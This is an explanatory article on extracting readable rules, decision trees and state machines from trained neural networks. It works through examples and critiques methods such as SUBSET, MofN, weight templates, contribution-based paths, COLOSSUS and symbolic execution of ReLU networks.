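# Symbolic summaries of neural network pathways: extracting readable rules from trained models

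## What a symbolic pathway summary is

A symbolic pathway summary uses rules, a decision tree, a state machine or a formula to describe how some of the parts of a trained neural network carry an input to an output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. The finished network may sort DNA sequences or heart patients very well, but a reader can't tell from the numbers why it produces a given output. A symbolic summary replaces the numbers with readable statements, such as "if the first two conditions hold and the third does not, the output is yes". It is useful to the extent that it matches the network's actual behaviour and is short enough for a person to read in full.

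"Symbolic pathway summary" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. Most of the work it covers is called rule extraction, which means deriving if-then rules from a trained network. The abbreviation QSM has no settled meaning for neural networks. Its documented use is for query-driven state merging, a method of inferring a state machine by merging states and asking a user questions. *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction* (Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues, 2008) gave the method this name.

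### Units, weights and pathways

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews the literature on feedforward networks, in which units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the values that describe the case, one or more hidden layers follow, and the output layer gives the prediction. Each hidden or output unit computes its activation from the layer before it. Recurrent networks instead process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Training either kind of network means changing its weights and biases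 to reduce the error in its output.

Suppose a unit has three inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights of 2, 2 and −3 and a bias of −3, and it switches on when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. If only the first two inputs are on, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the unit is on. If the third input is also on, the total falls to −2, and if only the second is on, it is −1. Only one of the eight possible inputs activates the unit, and the rule "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃" describes it completely. The same rule fits many other settings of the weights, such as 2.1, 1.8 and −3.4. Alexander and Mozer built a method on this in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. Their "weight templates" are regions of the space of possible weights, each corresponding to a particular symbolic expression.

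Many trained units use a smooth function where the example has a switch. With the sigmoid function, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, the same unit outputs about 0.73 when the input satisfies the rule and about 0.27 when x₁ is off. Writing the rule down requires treating 0.73 as "on" and 0.27 as "off". This step, called discretisation, discards the exact values, which the next layer still receives.

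A pathway is a set of connected units and weights that carries a given input, or a class of inputs, to an output. Even a small network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units each and one output has 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 routes from an input to the output. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, Baba, Enbutu and Yoda dealt with this in 1990 by multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products for all the routes between one input and one output. The total, which they called the causal index, indicates whether the input tends to raise or lower the output, and how strongly. Unlike the rule for the three-input unit, the index cannot express that two inputs matter only in combination.

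Rules for single units still have to be combined. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the link between logic and networks with three rules drawn as a network, with one unit per letter: A if B and C; B if C and E and not D; D if E. (The drawing follows a system that builds a network from known rules, the reverse of extraction.) B needs E on and D off, but D is on whenever E is. If each of these units comes on only when its rule holds, A and B never come on. The pathway from E to A therefore carries no signal, which a reader can discover only by substituting one rule into another.

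### The forms a summary can take

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) calls a language symbolic if both people and computers can interpret it. The paper adds three conditions from earlier work: a set of symbols, a grammar for combining them in possibly endless ways, and meanings for both the symbols and their combinations. A table of weights typically fails these conditions because its size is fixed and a single entry usually means nothing without its neighbours.

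The simplest symbolic summary is an if-then rule. For a network with on-off inputs, El Mekkaoui and colleagues give the pattern "if x₁ and not x₂ and x₅, then class o₁". For continuous inputs, the conditions are ranges, such as "x below 4". Oblique rules compare weighted sums of several inputs with a threshold. They match a unit's arithmetic more closely but are harder to read.

A decision tree is a series of questions about conditions, where each answer leads to another question or to a final class. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, a program that extracts such trees from a network. Its questions can take an "m-of-n" form, which tests whether at least m of n conditions are true. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} means "a and not b, or a and c, or not b and c". A network's units add up weighted evidence, so a threshold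 on a count is often a natural way to describe them.

A symbolic summary of a network that reads sequences is usually a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and a table giving the next state for each symbol. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) gives the example of a machine that accepts strings repeating "ab". It has two states and starts in the accepting one. An "a" moves it to the other state, and a "b" brings it back. The machine accepts "abab" because the string ends in the accepting state. It rejects "aba", which ends in the other state, and "abb", because the starting state has no transition for "b".

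Formulas and programs are more recent forms of summary. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) rewrites a network's output as a sparse collection of AND and OR interactions among its inputs. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) extracts a formula from a network built for the purpose, using a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) converts a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, into a graph readable as a functional program. Each node is a reusable computation, a gate determines when it runs, and the edges pass results along. The paper calls this graph a "Q-model", a term unrelated to QSM.

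### Local and global, inside and outside

A summary can be local, explaining the output for one input, or global, covering all inputs. To make a local summary, a researcher typically generates inputs similar to the original, records the network's output for each, fits a small tree to these pairs and reads a rule from the tree. The rule might be that this applicant was refused a loan because of low income, and it could be wrong for an applicant with different debts. Of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues catalogued, 78 are global and only 3 are local. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) also treats global rules as the stronger kind of interpretability. However, global rules tend to be longer because they have to cover far more cases.

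Methods also differ in how much of the network they use. A pedagogical method, such as TREPAN, uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could also extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no units. A decompositional method derives a rule for each hidden and output unit, then substitutes the rules into one another until only inputs and outputs remain. Eclectic methods fall between the two, examining the units but producing rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

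Strictly speaking, only a method that examines a network's internals can summarise a pathway. A pedagogical rule set treats the whole network as a single pathway and does not describe what happens inside it. Both kinds of method belong in the same discussion because researchers have mostly judged them by the same measures, and because readers often cannot tell from a rule set which kind produced it.

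Research on rule extraction began when neural networks became useful enough for their lack of explanations to matter. The earliest method covered in the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues is Gallant's, published in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. Interest in rule extraction then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did. It revived with deep networks, which have many hidden layers and are much larger than the networks the early methods were designed for. Most of the reviewed methods suit networks with at most three hidden layers, and *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* notes that the work of the 1990s dealt with data as small as the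 Iris set, a table of flower measurements. Part of the new work, called mechanistic interpretability, has an aim close to that of the older decompositional methods. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), it aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Write N(x) for the network's output on input x and R(x) for the output that the rules give. On a set of n test inputs that played no part in making the rules,

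fidelity = (number of test inputs for which R(x) = N(x)) / n.

If N(x) is replaced with the correct answer, the same fraction gives the accuracy of the rules. Rules can match the correct answers more or less often than they match the network. For example, Craven and Shavlik extracted a tree from a network trained to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts. The tree was right on 87.6% of test sequences and agreed with the network on 85.7%.

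Whether this counts as success depends on what the tree is for. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley takes up an argument that Zhou made in 2004. When a network is wrong about an input, the rules must either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Someone who plans to replace the network with the rules should want accuracy, but someone who will keep using the network and wants to know what it does should want fidelity, because rules that correct the network's mistakes hide its weaknesses. Zhou and Bewley both reject a compromise between the two aims, and the relevant one for a symbolic pathway summary is fidelity.

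A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a network outputs "no" on 95% of inputs, a rule that always outputs "no" has 95% fidelity but contains no information about what makes the network output "yes". A rule set with 96% fidelity may be only slightly better. Over 1,000 inputs, the network outputs "yes" 50 times, and the rules might match only 10 of these, the cases people would want explained, while matching every "no". Reporting fidelity separately for each output reveals the problem, because on the "yes" inputs the constant rule scores 0% and the rule set scores 20%.

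Another baseline comes from accuracy alone, since two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, even if neither was derived from the other. On the promoter task, the network's accuracy was 90.6%. C4.5, a standard program that learned a tree from the data without using the network, reached 84.4%. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on about 78% of sequences (0.906 × 0.844 + 0.094 × 0.156). Errors tend to cluster on hard cases, so the real agreement was probably higher. Craven and Shavlik report fidelity only for the extracted tree, so we don't know how much of its 85.7% came from using the network.

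The choice of test inputs matters too, especially for a network that controls something. Bewley describes decision trees fitted to car-driving policies. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the decisions in an unseen test set, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Each small disagreement with the original policy puts the car in a slightly different position, and these differences build up until the car reaches situations that the test set did not contain.

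### Rule-set size

Researchers usually use size as a proxy for comprehensibility, which is harder to measure. They count rules, conditions per rule, or the nodes of a tree, and the choice can reverse a comparison. On a task of finding protein-coding regions in DNA, Craven and Shavlik compared C4.5 with ID2-of-3, which also learns directly from data but uses m-of-n tests. The C4.5 trees averaged 155 internal nodes and the ID2-of-3 trees 66, but the C4.5 trees had fewer symbols, 155 compared with 455. The trees extracted from the network were small on both measures, with 10 nodes and 36 symbols, partly because the experimenters had limited them to 15 nodes. Notation alone can also change the count. The single condition "at least 5 of these 10" becomes 252 separate rules if each rule has to be a plain list of conditions joined by "and".

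Fidelity and size have to be judged together. If a network has on-off inputs, a table that lists its output for every possible input always matches it exactly, and each line of the table is a rule. With 20 inputs, though, the table has 1,048,576 lines. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* contrasts its own exact formulas with rules extracted after ordinary training, which it says leave an "irreducible fidelity gap". That claim is too strong for networks with on-off inputs.

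### Mechanistic faithfulness

Even a short rule set with perfect fidelity may misdescribe how the network reaches its outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the rules describe the steps the network takes. Consider two small networks that both output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Network 1 has a hidden unit for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", and it outputs "yes" when the first unit is active and the second is not. Network 2 has a hidden unit for "only the left input is on" and another for "only the right input is on", and it outputs "yes" when either unit is active. The networks agree on all four possible inputs, so a rule set that describes the steps of network 1 has 100% fidelity to network 2 even though network 2 takes different steps.

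We can reveal this by interfering with the units, but not by further testing of outputs. If we force the "at least one" unit in network 1 to stay off, the output is "no" for every input. If we force the "only the left" unit in network 2 to stay off, the output is still "yes" when only the right input is on. A mechanistically faithful summary would predict both results.

Few of the classical measures include such a check, but some methods build a partial one into the extraction. Merrill and Tsilivis merge two states of a draft machine only if both accept or both reject, and the network's hidden states at those two points are nearly parallel vectors. The output condition protects fidelity on the strings used for extraction. The hidden-state condition ties the machine to distinctions inside the network, although similar activations alone do not prove that the network uses those distinctions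 as the machine's transition table implies.

A pathway is easier to summarize symbolically when each unit represents one thing. Decompositional methods assume that each unit behaves like an on-off variable with a meaning in the domain. El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that concepts are commonly spread over many units and that each unit contributes to many concepts (a unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic). Rules may then need to refer to patterns across groups of units, and a summary written unit by unit could be correct in every line without letting a reader tell what any line is about.

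## How a pathway is turned into rules

Decompositional methods differ in their details, but most of them go through the same five steps.

1. Select the pathway by removing the links and units that seem to make little difference to the output.
2. Discretise the activations of the remaining units, usually to on and off.
3. Write a rule for each unit that states which combinations of its inputs turn it on.
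4. Substitute the rules into one another, layer by layer, until they mention only the network's inputs and outputs.
5. Simplify the result by deleting repeated, redundant and impossible conditions.

When extracted rules disagree with the network, the cause lies in one of the first three steps. Selection and discretisation discard information. A unit's rule can be written exactly, but for a unit with many inputs the exact rule is often very long or very slow to find, so most programs use an approximation. Substitution and simplification add no errors because they are ordinary logic.

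### A worked example

The following network has three inputs (each 0 or 1), two hidden units and one output unit. The function step(z) equals 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise.

h₁ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

h₂ = step(2x₃ + 0.1x₁ − 1)

y = step(2h₁ − 1.5h₂ − 1)

We select the pathway by removing the weakest link, which runs from x₁ to h₂ and has a weight of 0.1. The units are already either on or off, so we don't need to discretise them.

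Next we write a rule for each unit. One active input gives h₁ a total of −0.5 and two give it 0.5, so h₁ is on when x₁ and x₂ are both on. Without the weak link, h₂ has a total of 1 when x₃ is on and −1 when x₃ is off, so h₂ copies x₃. The output unit's total is 1 if only h₁ is on, −0.5 if both hidden units are on, and −1 or lower if h₁ is off, so its rule is "h₁ and not h₂". Substituting the rules for the hidden units gives "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃", which needs no simplification.

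With the link in place, the total for h₂ is 1 or 1.1 when x₃ is on and −1 or −0.9 when x₃ is off. The link shifts the total slightly but never moves it across zero, so removing it doesn't change the output, and the rule matches the network on all eight possible inputs.

If the weight of that link changes from 0.1 to 1.2, the total for h₂ is 0.2 when x₁ is on and x₃ is off, so h₂ now comes on whenever x₁ or x₃ is on. The output still requires h₁ on and h₂ off. But h₁ requires x₁, which also turns on h₂, so the network outputs 0 for every input. Substitution gives the same result, because "x₁ and x₂ and not (x₁ or x₃)" is a contradiction.

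Someone who ignores the link will still extract the rule "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃". This rule fires only on the input (1,1,0), where the network outputs 0. On the other seven inputs, the rule and the network both output 0, so the rule's fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%. But the rule is wrong on the only input where it fires, and a rule that always outputs 0 would have perfect fidelity.

A stricter test than fidelity is whether the rule holds, meaning that every input that meets its conditions gives the stated output. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as a formal decision problem. The rule here fails the test because of the single counterexample (1,1,0), despite its 87.5% fidelity.

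### Deciding what to keep

Weight size is the simplest guide to which links matter, but it is unreliable. We can safely drop a link only if it never moves the receiving unit's total across the threshold, and whether it does depends on the other weights and the bias. A single cutoff for the whole network would probably have kept the link of 1.2, which is heavier than either link into h₁, whereas keeping only the heaviest link into each unit would have dropped it.

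Small weights also add up. If h₂ had eleven more inputs with a weight of 0.1 each, they could turn it on together, although each looks negligible alone. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) identify this as the main source of error in extracted rules. They add that the only way to rule out such errors entirely is to copy each unit and all its links, which would reproduce the network.

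Another approach is to remove links and see what changes. One part of Towell and Shavlik's program sets a group of links to zero, runs all the training examples through the network, and keeps the group only if the receiving unit switches on or off for at least one example. This takes the threshold into account, but the result depends on which examples are in the training data. In the network with the 1.2 link, removing that link changes h₂ only for the inputs (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). If the training examples include neither, the program will discard the link and extract the wrong rule.

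Discretisation can fail in a similar way. Suppose that two hidden units can each output 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and that the next unit turns on when their sum exceeds 0.8. No rule that treats each output as simply on or off can be right for every pair. If we count 0.5 as off, "both off" covers the pair 0.5 and 0.5, which turns the next unit on, and the pair 0.1 and 0.1, which does not. If we count 0.5 as on, "one on, one off" covers 0.9 and 0.1, which turns it on, and 0.5 and 0.1, which does not.

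Towell and Shavlik assume this won't happen, because a trained unit's activation is usually close to 0 or 1, and they point out that a steeper sigmoid function can force it there. *NeuroRule* (2017) allows for more than two values. Its algorithm clusters each hidden unit's activations, replaces each activation with its cluster's value, and checks the network's accuracy with these replacements before writing any rules. It then lists the combinations of clustered values, computes the output for each, and writes rules from hidden units to outputs. Finally, it writes rules from inputs to hidden units, but only for the activation values that appear in the first set of rules.

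In the example given there, the three hidden units depend on four, two and five inputs respectively. If each input is either on or off, there are 16, 4 and 32 combinations to check, and only five activation values need their own rules. The method stays manageable because so few links into each unit remain. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that fits decision trees to a network's activations, lets the user choose whether the rules refer to units being on or off or to their numerical values.

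### Searching for sufficient subsets

In the worked example, each unit had two inputs, so we could read its rule from a few sums. For units with more inputs, the classic method is to search for sufficient subsets, which are sets of incoming links that guarantee a total above the threshold whatever the values of the remaining inputs. Each such set becomes a rule.

Suppose that unit A has inputs B, C, D and E with weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1, and comes on when their weighted sum exceeds 1.5. If B, C and D are on, the sum is at least 2 even if E is on, so "B and C and D" is sufficient. If E is off, any two of the others will do. The search therefore returns four rules:

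- B and C and D
- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E

It also finds "B and C and D and not E", which it deletes because the first rule already covers that case.

The signs of the weights make the search easier. Because activations are never negative, a link with a positive weight can help turn the unit on only when its input is on, and a link with a negative weight only when its input is off, so the program never has to try "not B" or "E". But each link can still be in or out of a subset, so k links give 2ᵏ subsets. That is 16 for unit A, about a million for a unit with 20 links and about a billion for one with 30. A full search gives exact rules for on-off units, but Towell and Shavlik expect it to be practical only for simple networks on small problems.

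Programs for real tasks therefore limit the search. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed no more than four conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik report that this still produced more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 output units. A cap like this also fails when the task needs long rules. For one of the two DNA tasks that Towell and Shavlik studied, the lowest cap that looked safe could have required considering more than 100,000 sets of conditions.

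They limited the number of rules instead. Their version of the search, SUBSET, first looks for sets of positive links that exceed the threshold on their own. For each one, it then looks for sets of negative links strong enough to cancel it. The resulting rule requires the whole positive set to be on and no cancelling set to be fully on.

The two DNA tasks were recognizing promoters, described in the previous section, and finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the parts it removes. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The rules agreed with the network on 87% of the training examples for promoters and 86% for splice junctions. Both rule sets were too long to take in, and matching the network more closely would have required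 many more rules.

Substituting the hidden units' rules into an output unit's rules makes the rule set longer. If an output unit needs three hidden units to be on, and each of them has four alternative rules, the output has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules in terms of the inputs. Negation can produce even more rules, because a unit with four rules of three conditions each is off only when at least one condition in every rule fails, which can happen in 3⁴ = 81 ways before simplification. DeepRED and ECLAIRE, two later programs for deeper networks, avoid searching through the weights by learning rules from recorded activations.

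### Grouping similar weights

The four rules for unit A follow a simple pattern. B, C and D have the same weight and E has the negative of that weight, so the unit is on when at least three of the four conditions B, C, D and not E hold. Towell and Shavlik kept finding such patterns in SUBSET's output, and they designed a second program, MofN, to look for these M-of-N rules directly. The program treats links with similar weights as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many of a group are active.

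MofN first clusters each unit's incoming links by weight, merging the closest clusters until none are within 0.25 of each other. It replaces every weight with the average of its cluster. It then deletes clusters that can't affect the unit and clusters that never affected it on any training example. These changes can alter when a unit comes on, so MofN retrains the biases while holding the weights fixed. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule and removes the numbers from the rule where it can.

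One unit in the paper has seven incoming links, which clustering sorts into four light links with an average weight of 1.1 and three heavy links with an average weight of 6.1. Two heavy links contribute 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on, but one heavy link and all four light ones contribute only 10.5, which is too little. The light links therefore never affect whether the unit turns on, and the rule becomes that the unit is on when at least 2 of the 3 heavy links are active.

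If more than one cluster matters, the result is less tidy. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is on when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

Three rules can replace this inequality: at least two of the first group; at least one of the first group and two of the second; or all of the second group. If the replacement would need more than five rules, MofN keeps the inequality.

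Clustering makes MofN much faster than SUBSET: its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, rather than exponentially. For promoters, MofN reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules. Five of the nine still compare a weighted count with a threshold, so a reader has to do some arithmetic to apply them. Towell and Shavlik themselves call the rules "somewhat murky", though vastly more comprehensible than the network.

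MofN also had higher fidelity than SUBSET. On the training examples, its rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But when the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so the rules were correct in the other 90% of those cases. Towell and Shavlik argue that extraction works like pruning and removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This makes the rules more accurate but less faithful to the network.

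The pattern arises because MofN's final rules exactly match the network left after averaging, deletion and retraining of the biases. The rules therefore omit any behavior of the original network that those steps changed.

MofN also relies on an unusual kind of network, one whose hidden units have meaningful labels before training. Towell and Shavlik used a companion program, KBANN, to translate textbook rules about DNA into a network, then trained it. Each hidden unit started with a label such as "the sequence around position −10 looks right". The extracted rules reuse these labels on the assumption that training has not changed what the units respond to. An ordinary network starts from random weights, so it has no labels to reuse, and Towell and Shavlik list this among the method's limitations. They also suspect that DNA tasks suit counting rules, since a promoter can work if enough of several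 possible chemical bonds form.

### Matching weights to templates

Alexander and Mozer start from the possible M-of-N rules and look for the one that best matches a unit's weights. For inputs of 0 and 1, the weight template for an M-of-N rule sets the N relevant weights to p, or to −p for negated conditions, and all other weights to 0. The bias is (0.5 + q − M)p, where q is the number of negated conditions. For each template, the program chooses the p that brings it closest to the unit's actual weights and bias, then picks the rule whose template is closest overall.

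We can apply this to h₂ from the worked example. The template for "x₃" gives x₁, x₃ and the bias the values 0, p and −0.5p, and the template for "x₁ or x₃" gives them p, p and −0.5p. When the weight from x₁ is 0.1, the squared distances to the two templates are 0.01 and 2.01, so the program correctly picks "x₃". When the weight is 1.2, the distances are 1.44 and 0.36, so it correctly picks "x₁ or x₃". This method would have avoided the error that came from ignoring the link.

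The program makes a different error when the weight is 0.9. The distances are then 0.81 and 0.67, so it picks "x₁ or x₃", although x₁ alone gives h₂ a total of −0.1 and leaves it off. The extracted rule for the output would be a contradiction, while the network still outputs 1 for (1,1,0). Two sets of weights can be close together but on opposite sides of a threshold. Alexander and Mozer's extraction error, the squared distance divided by the squared length of the actual weight vector, gives some warning of this. It is about 12% for a weight of 0.9 and 6% for 1.2, but it doesn't show which rule is wrong.

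If the inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the program needs at most one template for each choice of M and N, because the best candidate always uses the N heaviest weights. A unit with ten inputs then needs only 30 templates, although it has 393,660 possible M-of-N expressions. A unit with twenty inputs needs 110, out of more than 46 billion expressions.

The resulting rules are short. For promoters, Alexander and Mozer extracted a single rule that requires at least 5 of 13 listed positions to hold a particular nucleotide. It was right on 87.6% of test sequences, compared with 94.2% for the network. On two other tasks, predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes and diagnosing breast tumours, the rules' accuracy was within a percentage point of the networks'. Alexander and Mozer report no fidelity for these tasks. They accept that MofN should be more accurate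 than their method, but object that a rule with seven weighted groups, such as one that MofN extracted for promoters, may not count as symbolic.

### Following one input through the layers

The methods described so far characterize each unit for all its possible inputs. A more recent approach runs one input at a time through the network, records which links carried the signal, and then combines the records from many inputs. Seidel and Borghoff (2025) build decision trees this way in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*.

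The program measures each link by its contribution, which is the link's weight multiplied by the activation it carries. A contribution is relevant if it makes up at least a set share, θ, of the receiving unit's total input and exceeds an absolute cutoff, ε. The program starts at the output and marks the units in the last hidden layer that make a relevant contribution to it. Each of these units becomes an edge in a "decision path", labelled with the input values that made a relevant contribution to that unit.

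If there are more hidden layers, the program replaces each edge with a smaller path made from the units one layer further back that made a relevant contribution to the unit in question. It repeats this until it reaches the first hidden layer. The order of units from the same layer is arbitrary. Once it has a path for every input supplied, the program merges the paths into a tree.

Contribution has an advantage over weight size because it reflects what happened on a particular input. In the altered example, the faulty rule left out the lighter link from x₁, but on the input (1,1,0) that link sends 1.2 to h₂, while the heavier link from x₃ sends nothing.

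But under this definition, a unit or input with the value 0 contributes 0, so it can never be relevant, even if the output depends on its being off. In the original network, with the weight of 0.1, the same input (1,1,0) gives an output of 1 because h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Since h₂ contributes 0, the decision path contains only h₁, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. It leaves out "not x₃", so read as a rule it is wrong for (1,1,1). Coding the inputs as −1 and 1 would not help, because h₂ would still output 0 when it is off. The path for (1,1,1) does include x₃, so a merged tree might separate the two cases, but Seidel and Borghoff explain the merging only in outline. Their own illustration also uses 0 as an input value, for flat terrain.

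Seidel and Borghoff tested the method by building a prototype in Java. It reads networks saved by Keras, a common software library, and can handle image networks by rewriting their convolutional layers, in which each unit sees only a small patch of the image, as ordinary layers with most links missing. The article shows that the procedure runs, but it gives no figures for fidelity or the size of the trees. Seidel and Borghoff leave fidelity measurements to future work, so there is little support for the word "equivalent" in the title. They also note that stricter relevance settings make the paths clearer but less accurate. They expect the effort to grow with the depth of the network, since each added layer means more paths to trace, and they leave out recurrent networks and Transformers.

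### Comparing weights by direction

In *Rule Extraction in Trained Feedforward Deep Neural Networks*, Negro and Pons (2024) look for what they call the critical path. Their algorithm, COLOSSUS, uses a different measure of relevance, cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

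For each layer, the algorithm collects the totals that the units receive before the activation function into a vector. It then computes the cosine between this vector and the vector of weights that the same units give to a given input. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, the input is critical. The algorithm applies the same test to later layers to find the critical hidden units. It then writes a formula that joins the critical units of each layer with "and" and links the layers by logical implication.

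On the input (1,1,0), the totals for h₁ and h₂ in the original worked example are 0.5 and −0.9. The weights to these units are 1 and 0.1 from x₁, 1 and 0 from x₂, and 0 and 2 from x₃. Their cosines with the totals are 0.40, 0.49 and −0.87. With a threshold of 0.6, which Negro and Pons use in one of their tests, none of the three inputs would be critical, although the output depends on all of them. The cosine also doesn't reflect the size of the weights. If the weight of 2 from x₃ were 0.002, the cosine would still be −0.87. If the next layer has only one unit, each vector contains a single number, so the cosine is always 1 or −1 and shows only whether the two numbers have the same sign.

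Negro and Pons tested COLOSSUS on two small, standard data sets. The first contains chemical measurements of wines made from three grape varieties. The network had 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 12 units, and its accuracy was 92%. The algorithm found the same single critical input for all three classes, the amount of proline. Its formula for the third class is the same as its formula for the first, except that it lacks one hidden unit. To improve the explanation, the procedure then added three more measurements, chosen because their values had the highest entropy, meaning that they varied most unpredictably in the data. It did not use the network's weights to choose them.

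The final rules give a range for each of the four measurements. For example, a wine of the first class has between 680 and 1,680 units of proline. These limits are the lowest and highest values recorded for wines of that class, so they too come from the data and not from the network. Every wine in the data therefore falls within the ranges for its own class, and errors can arise only where the ranges of two classes overlap.

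A distance formula is supposed to settle overlaps between classes. It subtracts the class's lowest flavonoid value from the wine's proline value, subtracts the same proline value from the class's highest flavonoid value, and adds the two results. The proline value cancels out, leaving only the width of the class's flavonoid range. That width is the same for every wine, so the formula as printed decides every overlap between the same two classes the same way.

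The rules were right for 97% of the wines, which was better than the network. This is a problem for rules meant to explain the network, because if both accuracy figures refer to the same wines, the rules and the network must disagree on at least 5% of them.

The second data set describes breast tumours, and the network was right in 99% of cases. COLOSSUS marked 16 of the 30 inputs as critical, along with 5 units in the first hidden layer and 8 in the second. The formulas for benign and malignant tumours were identical. Negro and Pons explain that with a single output unit the algorithm produces one set of rules for both classes. But a doctor can't learn from a shared pathway why the network chooses one class over the other. Only the ranges separate the classes, and again they come from the data. The rules were 95% accurate.

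In both tests, Negro and Pons scored the rules against the true classes rather than the network's predictions, so the fidelity of COLOSSUS is unknown. The method covers only feedforward classifiers of tabular data, and the two acknowledge that larger data sets and networks could cause unforeseen difficulties. A more basic problem is that, apart from the choice of some measurements, anyone could have written the same ranges from the labelled data without training a network.

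## What theory says about exact conversion and its size

The extraction methods described so far drop links, round activations or sample inputs, and each of these steps can make the rules differ from the network. A large class of networks can be converted without any of them. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) argues that any network with piecewise linear activation functions is exactly equivalent to a decision tree. The equivalence holds, but the tree can be vastly larger than the network. Mainly for that reason, the equivalence doesn't support Aytekin's conclusion that such networks are "interpretable by design" and that the idea of the black box is obsolete.

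### One formula for each on-off pattern

A standard activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive, in which case it outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Both behaviours are linear, so if we fix which units are on, the whole network is a chain of linear functions, which is equivalent to a single linear function.

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, use a small network with inputs a and b, four units in the first hidden layer and three in the second:

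h₁ = ReLU(a + 2b), h₂ = ReLU(a − 2b), h₃ = ReLU(−a − 2b), h₄ = ReLU(−a + 2b)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 2), k₂ = ReLU(h₁ − 6), k₃ = ReLU(h₄ − 6)

y = −k₁ + 3k₂ + 3k₃

If a is 8 and b is 1, then h₁ is 10, h₂ is 6, and h₃ and h₄ are off. In the second layer, k₁ is 14, k₂ is 4 and k₃ is off, so y = −14 + 12 = −2. Every input that switches on the same units has k₁ = 2a − 2 and k₂ = a + 2b − 6, so y = −(2a − 2) + 3(a + 2b − 6) = a + 6b − 16.

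The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that these regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. A list of inequalities can therefore describe each region. The region in the example becomes the rule "if a + 2b ≥ 0 and a − 2b ≥ 0 and 2a − 2 ≥ 0 and a + 2b − 6 ≥ 0, then y = a + 6b − 16". This rule is oblique because its conditions use weighted sums. Unlike the discretised rules of the previous section, it keeps the exact activations, because the on-off states only select the formula.

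The argument needs activation functions made of straight pieces, so it doesn't work for the sigmoid, which is curved everywhere. Aytekin extends the argument to convolutional networks and to networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer. It doesn't cover a typical Transformer, which multiplies activations by one another and often uses smooth activation functions.

### Deriving the tree by symbolic execution

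Symbolic execution is a technique from software testing that runs a program on letters in place of numbers and follows every branch. To apply it here, Schlüter and Nolte first rewrite the network as a program with two kinds of statement. One computes weighted sums, and the other sets a value to zero if it is negative. The program has no loops, so every path through it ends. (A recurrent network repeats its computation for as long as the sequence lasts, so no single finite tree of this kind covers sequences of every length.)

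The execution starts with the symbols a and b. At a weighted sum, it substitutes the current formulas and multiplies out, which takes only a matrix multiplication. At an "if", it splits into two branches and records each branch's condition in terms of a and b.

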